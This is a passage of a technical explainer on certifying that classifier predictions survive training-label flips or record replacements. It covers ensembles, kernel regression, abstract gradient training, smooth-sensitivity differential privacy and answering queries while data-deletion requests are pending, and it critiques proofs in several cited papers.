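Suppose six training points contribute 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.3. The sum is 1.1, so the model predicts +1. Flipping the first label lowers the sum by 1.0, to 0.1, and the prediction stays the same. Also flipping the second label lowers it by another 0.8, to −0.7, and the prediction changes. The exact certified budget is therefore one flip.

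A similar method works for wide networks trained with a regularized squared-error loss, which are equivalent to kernel regression, another kernel method. The prediction is again a weighted sum of the labels. But calculating the weights requires the similarity between every pair of training points, which for 50,000 points is a table of 2.5 billion entries.

These certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. If a network's narrowest layer has w neurons, its output differs from that of the infinitely wide network by at most an amount proportional to ln(w)/√w, with high probability. This bound shrinks slowly as w grows. ln(w)/√w is about 0.22 for 1,000 neurons and 0.014 for a million. A certificate with a small margin might therefore not hold for a real network.

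Second, a small C makes the model easy to certify partly because training no longer adjusts the weights. This can reduce accuracy, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues say performance remains competitive.

### Exact certificates inside an ensemble

Mohgaonkar and colleagues then used these results to improve the certificates for partition ensembles. Suppose there are two classes, and four of five models vote for A while one votes for B. The vote-gap rule certifies one flip, because changing two votes would give B a majority. But if the four models that vote for A need 3, 5, 6 and 10 flips to switch to B, the prediction is safe for seven flips. The smallest successful attack changes the first two models, which takes 3 + 5 = 8 flips.

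With more than two classes, an attacker can also move a vote from A to a third class. This narrows the gap between A and B by only one, but may take fewer flips. Finding the combination of moves that needs the fewest flips is a knapsack problem, which their program solves in polynomial time. It is enough to find the fewest flips that let each rival overtake A, because the prediction still changes if some other class ends up with even more votes.

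The table shows the median number of flips that correctly classified test predictions can withstand under kernel regression with strong regularization. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images.

| Dataset | Number of models | Median certified flips |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 173 |
| MNIST | 12 | 356 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 82 |

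With 10 models, the vote-gap rule can certify at most five flips. The new method does much better because each model trains on thousands of images and can withstand many flips. With many models, each trains on so little data that one flip can change its vote, and the new method gives the same result as the vote-gap rule.

With weak regularization, certified robustness increased with the number of models, so fewer models aren't always better. The medians can't replace certified accuracy because they leave out misclassified inputs.

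A single model trained on all the data often did better still. On CIFAR-10, a wide-network classifier had nontrivial certified accuracy with up to 1,000 training labels (2%) flipped, while Levine and Feizi's ensembles certified no predictions beyond 500 flips. In separating ones from sevens, a single kernel regression model had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a budget where the best ensemble had 0%.

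These budgets are much larger than interval methods usually reach, but the neural networks are simple. For CIFAR-10, a separate pretrained network first turned each image into a list of features. The certified network had one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation, so its output was a linear function of those features. The certificate also assumes that the pretrained network didn't use the labels.

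Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that their method had significantly higher certified accuracy than AGT on CIFAR-10. They also used AGT's parameter bounds to certify the members of an ensemble of ordinary, finite-width networks, which gave better certificates than the vote-gap rule for small and moderate numbers of models. The two approaches can therefore be combined, with AGT certifying each model and the ensemble limiting how far any one change can spread.

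### The largest models so far

Most of the networks in these experiments are small, or only their last layers are trained on data that might change. Sosnin and colleagues, for example, trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons and about 77,000 parameters on GPT-2's features for film reviews. They trained it for three steps, each using all 40,000 reviews.

An October 2026 paper by Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker uses the largest underlying models. They trained classifiers to detect hate speech in tweets from the outputs of Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, language models with roughly one to two billion parameters, judging by their names. They also trained a classifier on top of ResNet-18, an image network, to separate photographs of animals from others. AGT bounded only the parameters of the added classifiers.

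These experiments certify limits on the expected gap between training loss and loss on new data, but they don't report how many individual predictions are certified correct or stable. That number could be computed from the same parameter sets. For a two-class model with cross-entropy loss, a prediction is correct whenever its loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69), so it is certified correct if the upper bound on its loss over Θ is below this value.

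## What does a certified-stable prediction allow in privacy and data deletion?

If a prediction is certified stable under one replacement, replacing any one person's record could not have changed the label. Someone who knows all the other records therefore learns nothing about that person's record from the label. A formal privacy guarantee requires more, because a service also has to answer queries whose predictions are not stable, and treating those queries differently can reveal something about the data.

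### Differential privacy for single predictions

Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomized procedure R is ε-differentially private if

P(R(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(R(D′) ∈ S)

for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of outputs. With ε = 0.1, changing one record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11. With ε = 2, the factor is 7.4. A weaker version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small number δ to the right-hand side.

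Private training adds noise while the model learns, so that the operator can publish the model itself. Private prediction keeps an ordinary model behind an interface and randomizes each answer. Dwork and Feldman formulated this approach in *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (2018). For a two-class model whose prediction f(x, θ) is 0 or 1, the service can draw random noise z and answer

1 if f(x, θ) + z > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

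Each answer uses up some privacy. By the simplest accounting rule, 100 answers with ε = 0.1 each have a combined ε of 10.

### Local, global and smooth sensitivity

The amount of noise needed depends on how far the prediction can move when one record changes. For a fixed input x, let g(D) be the prediction of the model trained on D, and let d(D, D′) be the number of records replaced between D and D′. There are three measures of sensitivity:

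- local: LS(D) = the largest |g(D) − g(D′)| over all neighbours D′ of D
- global: the largest LS(D) over all possible datasets D
- smooth: SS(D) = the largest LS(D′) × exp(−β·d(D, D′)) over all datasets D′

For a two-class model, the global sensitivity is 1 if there is any dataset on which changing one record flips the prediction. Adding Laplace noise with scale 1/ε then gives ε-differential privacy, but the scale is the same for every prediction, however stable.

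Adding no noise whenever the prediction is stable under one replacement would not be private, even though the local sensitivity is then 0. Suppose the prediction is 0 on both D and its neighbour D′, and no single replacement changes it on D, but a single replacement could change it on D′. The service would always answer 0 on D, but on D′ it would add noise and sometimes answer 1. Anyone who saw a 1 would know that the dataset isn't D, so the service would violate ε-differential privacy for every finite ε.

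Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith introduced smooth sensitivity in 2007 to solve this problem. They showed that a data-dependent noise scale is safe if it comes from a function S that satisfies two conditions for all neighbours D and D′:

S(D) ≥ LS(D) and S(D) ≤ e^β × S(D′)

The second condition makes the noise scale change slowly between neighboring datasets. Smooth sensitivity is the smallest function that satisfies both conditions. Adding Cauchy noise with scale 6S(D)/ε gives ε-differential privacy if β is at most ε/6.

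### From a certificate to a noise scale

Computing the smooth sensitivity directly would require the local sensitivity of every possible dataset. Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2025), in *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, bound it with stability certificates instead. If n* is the largest certified budget under replacement, then

SS(D) ≤ exp(−β·n*)

To prove this, let D′ be any dataset fewer than n* replacements away from D. D′ and all its neighbours are at most n* replacements from D, so training on any of them gives x the same label as training on D. The local sensitivity at D′ is therefore 0. Only datasets at least n* replacements away from D can have a local sensitivity of 1, and their discount is at most exp(−β·n*).

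With ε = 2, β can be 1/3. If n* = 15, the bound is e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, and the Cauchy scale is 6 × 0.0067 / 2, or about 0.02. Using the global value of 1 instead of this bound would give a scale of 3. The last column below gives the probability that the noise flips the answer.

| n* | Bound on smooth sensitivity | Cauchy scale | Flipped answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 45% |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 27% |
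| 10 | 0.036 | 0.11 | 6.7% |
| 15 | 0.0067 | 0.020 | 1.3% |

Comparing 0.02 with 3 exaggerates the benefit, because a service that relies on global sensitivity wouldn't use Cauchy noise. Laplace noise with scale 1/2 flips 18% of answers at ε = 2, so the certificate helps only if n* is at least 7. Randomized response, which reports the wrong label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), flips 12%, so beating it takes an n* of at least 9. Stronger privacy needs larger certificates, and at ε = 0.1 Cauchy noise beats Laplace noise only when n* reaches about 134.

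### Private predictions in practice

Wicker and colleagues describe three relevant experiments in a 2024 preprint of the same paper.

One experiment used a network with 512 hidden neurons, trained to classify 3,000 synthetic points drawn from two Gaussian clusters. The bound on smooth sensitivity was close to 1 near the decision boundary and fell exponentially with distance from it.

Fine-tuning a similar retinal-scan model on 7,754 drusen scans, treated as private, raised its accuracy on drusen scans from about 60% to as much as 86%, depending on the clipping threshold. Tighter clipping lowered accuracy but increased the share of stable predictions, which was well over 90% for small budgets. Accuracy fell quickly towards 50% as ε decreased when the noise was based on global sensitivity, but it stayed high at values of ε up to ten times smaller when the certified bound was used.

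On film reviews, a small network trained on GPT-2's features reached an accuracy of nearly 0.80, and some of its predictions were certified stable for budgets of up to 50. Longer training weakened the certificates. As before, accuracy stayed high at smaller values of ε than it did with global sensitivity.

These gains may be overstated. The preprint gives the bound as exp(−2β(n* + 1)) instead of exp(−β·n*). If n* is the true limit of the prediction's stability, the smooth sensitivity is exactly exp(−β·n*), so the preprint's formula is too small. In the example with n* = 15, it would make the noise almost 300 times too small. *Abstract Gradient Training* has the right exponent but reproduces the 2024 results, so the plotted accuracies may still reflect too little noise.

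Their new test on half-moons raises a similar question. They computed certificates for every budget from 1 to 15 at ε = 2 and describe some bounds as several orders of magnitude below 1. But with β at most 1/3, the bound can't fall below 0.0067, which is only about two orders of magnitude below 1.

### Does the noise scale change slowly enough?

Not every upper bound on the smooth sensitivity can safely set the noise scale, because a bound can violate the second condition on S. This contradicts Sosnin and colleagues, who write that any upper bound can be used, and the 2024 preprint, which also treats looser bounds as safe. Suppose the computed n* is 10 on one dataset and 5 on its neighbour because the interval bounds are looser there. The noise scales then differ by a factor of exp(5β), or 5.3 at β = 1/3, but the privacy proof allows only e^β, or 1.4.

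A jump of this size doesn't always break the guarantee. For a single yes-or-no answer at ε = 2, going from 10 to 5 raises the probability of a flipped answer from 6.7% to 27%, a factor of 4, which is below the permitted 7.4. But going from 15 to 5 raises it from 1.3% to 27%, a factor of 21, so the answer is no longer 2-differentially private.

The true limit of a prediction's stability can't jump. If no m replacements change the prediction on D, then no m − 1 replacements change it on a neighbour D′, because every dataset within m − 1 replacements of D′ is within m of D. For a computed n*, the same argument requires a relation between the parameter sets:

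Θₙ₋₁(D′) ⊆ Θₙ(D) for all neighbours D and D′ and every budget n ≥ 1

where Θₙ(D) is the set computed from D with budget n. *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* (2025) has a proof of this kind for a different certificate. It turns a certificate for one dataset into a certificate for its neighbour at a level one higher, which shows that the resulting score changes by at most 1.

In *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) recognize that the noise scale has to be smooth. They say the inequality this requires holds for exact parameter bounds and for "any sound orthotope overapproximation", meaning any box that contains all reachable parameters. They don't prove this, and it is false as stated. A method could return the tightest possible box for D and a box a thousand times wider for D′. Both boxes would be sound, but the second wouldn't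 fit inside the first, even if it were computed with a budget one smaller.

For AGT with plain IBP, however, the missing proof is short. Both training runs start from the same point. Suppose that before some training step, the box for D′ with budget n − 1 lies inside the box for D with budget n.

1. For every record the two datasets share, the gradient interval computed from the smaller box lies inside the one computed from the larger box, because narrower inputs never widen the result of interval arithmetic.
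2. The upper bound on the batch's gradient sum for D′ adds the b − n + 1 largest gradient bounds and n − 1 copies of the clipping threshold κ. The bound for D adds one gradient fewer and one more copy of κ.
3. No clipped gradient exceeds κ, so swapping the differing record's gradient, or any other if that one isn't in the sum, for κ can't lower the total. The bound for D is therefore at least as high. The same argument works for the lower bounds.
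4. After the update, the box for D′ still lies inside the box for D.

By induction, this holds for the final boxes, and IBP's bounds on the logits preserve it. The computed n* therefore changes by at most 1 between neighbours, and exp(−β·n*) is a valid noise scale, apart from rounding errors.

This proof doesn't cover CROWN, whose bounds can become looser when an interval gets narrower. For example, when CROWN uses parallel lines, its lower bound on ReLU(a) − ½a is 0 for a in [−1, 1], but −1/12 for a in the narrower interval [−1, 0.5]. The proof also doesn't cover optimization solvers that stop at a time limit, since they may get further on one dataset than on its neighbour.

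The proof also needs certificates for every budget up to some maximum. Wicker and colleagues recommend computing only a few, because they say fewer than ten usually give most of the benefit. Suppose a service computes certificates only for budgets 5 and 15. If the prediction would pass the check up to 15 on one dataset and up to 14 on its neighbour, the service uses 15 for the first and 5 for the second, a jump that breaks the guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker fill each missing budget with the sensitivity bound from the next larger one. This keeps the result an upper bound but doesn't prevent such jumps.

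One repair is to use exp(−β·n*/s), where s is the largest gap between consecutive budgets, counting from 0. This is smooth enough whenever the nesting holds, but it adds much more noise. The privacy proof is still incomplete for CROWN, for time-limited solvers, and for sparse lists of budgets without this correction.

### Regression and private training

Ghitu and Wicker extend the approach to regression, where a prediction may have no natural limits and the global sensitivity can be infinite. For each budget k, they bound the largest possible difference between an output reachable with k changes and one reachable with k + 1. They multiply each bound by exp(−βk) and take the maximum.

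Unlike the theorem's bound, the bound in their pseudocode can be too low, because it measures only how far the prediction can move from its nominal value with k changes. Suppose replacing one record with a new one raises a prediction by 1, and replacing the same record with another lowers it by 1. The two altered datasets are neighbours whose predictions differ by 2, but the pseudocode's bound for k = 1 could be as low as 1.

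On a dataset of 20,640 California house prices, their method's error at ε = 1 was 4.5 times lower than with noise based on global sensitivity, and over 30 times lower under (ε, δ)-differential privacy. But under pure ε-differential privacy, their method was less accurate than averaging the predictions of models trained on separate parts of the data and adding Laplace noise to the average. Cauchy noise occasionally produces huge errors, which do much more damage to numerical predictions than to yes-or-no ones.

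Abstract Gradient Sampling also applies the method to the trained parameters themselves, adding noise to them according to the width of AGT's intervals. Once the noisy parameters are private, the operator can publish them and answer any number of queries without further privacy loss. The algorithm can also add noise partway through training. The intervals then shrink back to a single point, because the rest of the training starts from parameters that are already private.

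The noise grows with the number of parameters, since the widths of all their intervals add up. For Cauchy noise, β can be at most ε/(6p) for a model with p parameters. The classifier for the digits 0 to 4 has 45 parameters, so β is at most 0.0074 at ε = 2, and even 15 replacements reduce the bound by only about 10%. The privacy guarantee therefore has to come mainly from narrow intervals rather than from the discount for distance.

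This classifier matched the non-private model's accuracy at ε = 1 with (ε, δ)-differential privacy, but needed ε = 15 with pure ε-differential privacy. DP-SGD, the standard private training method, also matched that accuracy at ε = 1 with (ε, δ)-differential privacy, using the same settings and exact privacy accounting. In tests that fine-tuned a language encoder for sentiment classification, DP-SGD alone was best in most settings, though combining the two methods did better with 10,000 training sentences.

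### Answering while deletion requests are pending

Deletion needs a weaker certificate than privacy. If a prediction is certified stable under the removal of any n or fewer training points, retraining without them would give the same label, provided the retraining uses the same seed and leaves gaps where the deleted points were. A service can therefore return this label before it retrains.

If 30 people have asked for deletion since the last training run, a query with n* = 40 under removal is safe to answer, but one with n* = 12 has to wait for retraining. The operator doesn't need to compute a new Θ for each request, because the certificate covers every choice of up to n* people.

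Certified-stable predictions could help with SISA, a method that trains an ensemble on separate parts of the data and retrains only the models affected by a deletion. Those models normally go offline while they retrain. Wicker and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore shut the service down by sending deletion requests. With 20 models, about 72 requests for random records are enough on average to hit every model. If each model could keep answering with up to ten requests pending, disabling all of them would take at least 20 × 11 = 220 requests. The models could keep answering only those queries for which their predictions have certificates.

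Sosnin and colleagues suggest that a system could stay online without risk to users' data if every query had a certificate. "Every" matters because if the service answers some queries and delays others, that choice depends on a Θ computed with the records it is supposed to forget. Each label it returns is the same as it would be after retraining, but the decision to answer might differ.

### What remains in the model

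Even when a predicted label is certified stable, the model's parameters still depend on the deleted records, and its confidence scores can too. For example, a model might approve a loan with 83% confidence now and 79% after retraining without those records. The label stays the same, but a service that publishes the score reveals the difference. To use the certificate for deletion, the service has to return only the label.

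Keeping the parameters may also be a legal problem. Wicker and colleagues note that a model that memorizes training data could itself count as personal data under European law. A certificate about the model's predictions doesn't establish whether the operator may legally keep the model.

Certified unlearning, by contrast, changes the model. An unlearning procedure U takes the trained model and a record to delete, and produces a new model without retraining from scratch. It satisfies ε-approximate unlearning if, for every set S of models,

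P(U's model ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model ∈ S)

and the same inequality holds with the two sides exchanged. This bounds a statistical distance between the unlearned model and one retrained without the record. With ε = 0.1, an outcome that has a probability of 50% after retraining has a probability of at most 55% after unlearning.

Sosnin and colleagues object that certified unlearning bounds the distance between parameters, which doesn't directly translate into guarantees on predictions. This is true when the bound is on the distance between two parameter vectors. A bound on the statistical distance between models also applies to everything computed from them, including labels and confidence scores, although it doesn't guarantee that any particular label is the same.

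| | Certified stable under removal | Certified unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Stay as they are | Change |
| Labels | Identical to those after retraining, for certified queries | Similar in probability, for all queries |
| Confidence scores | May still reflect deleted records | Similar in probability |

Certified unlearning covers more than a stability certificate, but it's harder to achieve for neural networks. According to Wicker and colleagues, existing methods that avoid retraining work only for linear or strongly convex models. For a neural network, an operator could use stability certificates to keep serving predictions while deletion requests accumulate, then retrain to remove the records' influence from the parameters.
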